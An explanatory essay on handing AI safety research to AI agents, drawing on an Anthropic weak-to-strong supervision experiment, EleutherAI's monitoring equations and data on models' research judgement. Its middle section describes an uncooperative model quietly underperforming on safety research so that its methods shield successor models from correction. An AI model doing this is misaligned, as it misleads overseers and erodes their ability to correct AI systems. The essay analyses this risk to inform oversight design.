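The first argument for delegating research to AI systems is speed. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, as in the experiments by Burns and co-authors. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

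Under EleutherAI's equations, if only people worked on monitoring while AI labour kept growing, the fraction of misbehaviour found and fixed would fall towards zero, and the uncooperative share would rise towards 100%. Developers who refuse to delegate monitoring to AI would therefore have to limit how much it contributes to the rest of development.

The case against using AI systems for safety research is that an uncooperative model could do the work slightly badly. Its weak results would look like the ordinary difficulty of the subject, and the methods it produced would then protect its successors from correction. Honest models could cause similar damage if all copies share the same errors and none notices them. Both dangers are greatest in work that is hard to score clearly, including much of alignment research.

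Anthropic's own data give reason for caution about models' judgement in particular. The company asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, according to a Claude judge that could see how the session ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

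Delegating a task to an AI system is easiest to defend when an outside check can score the result, as when the system searches transcripts for planted faults. People should keep deciding which tests to run and what counts as passing. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development instead of the newest ones. This would slow the work, and an older model may not recognise the newest model's faults.
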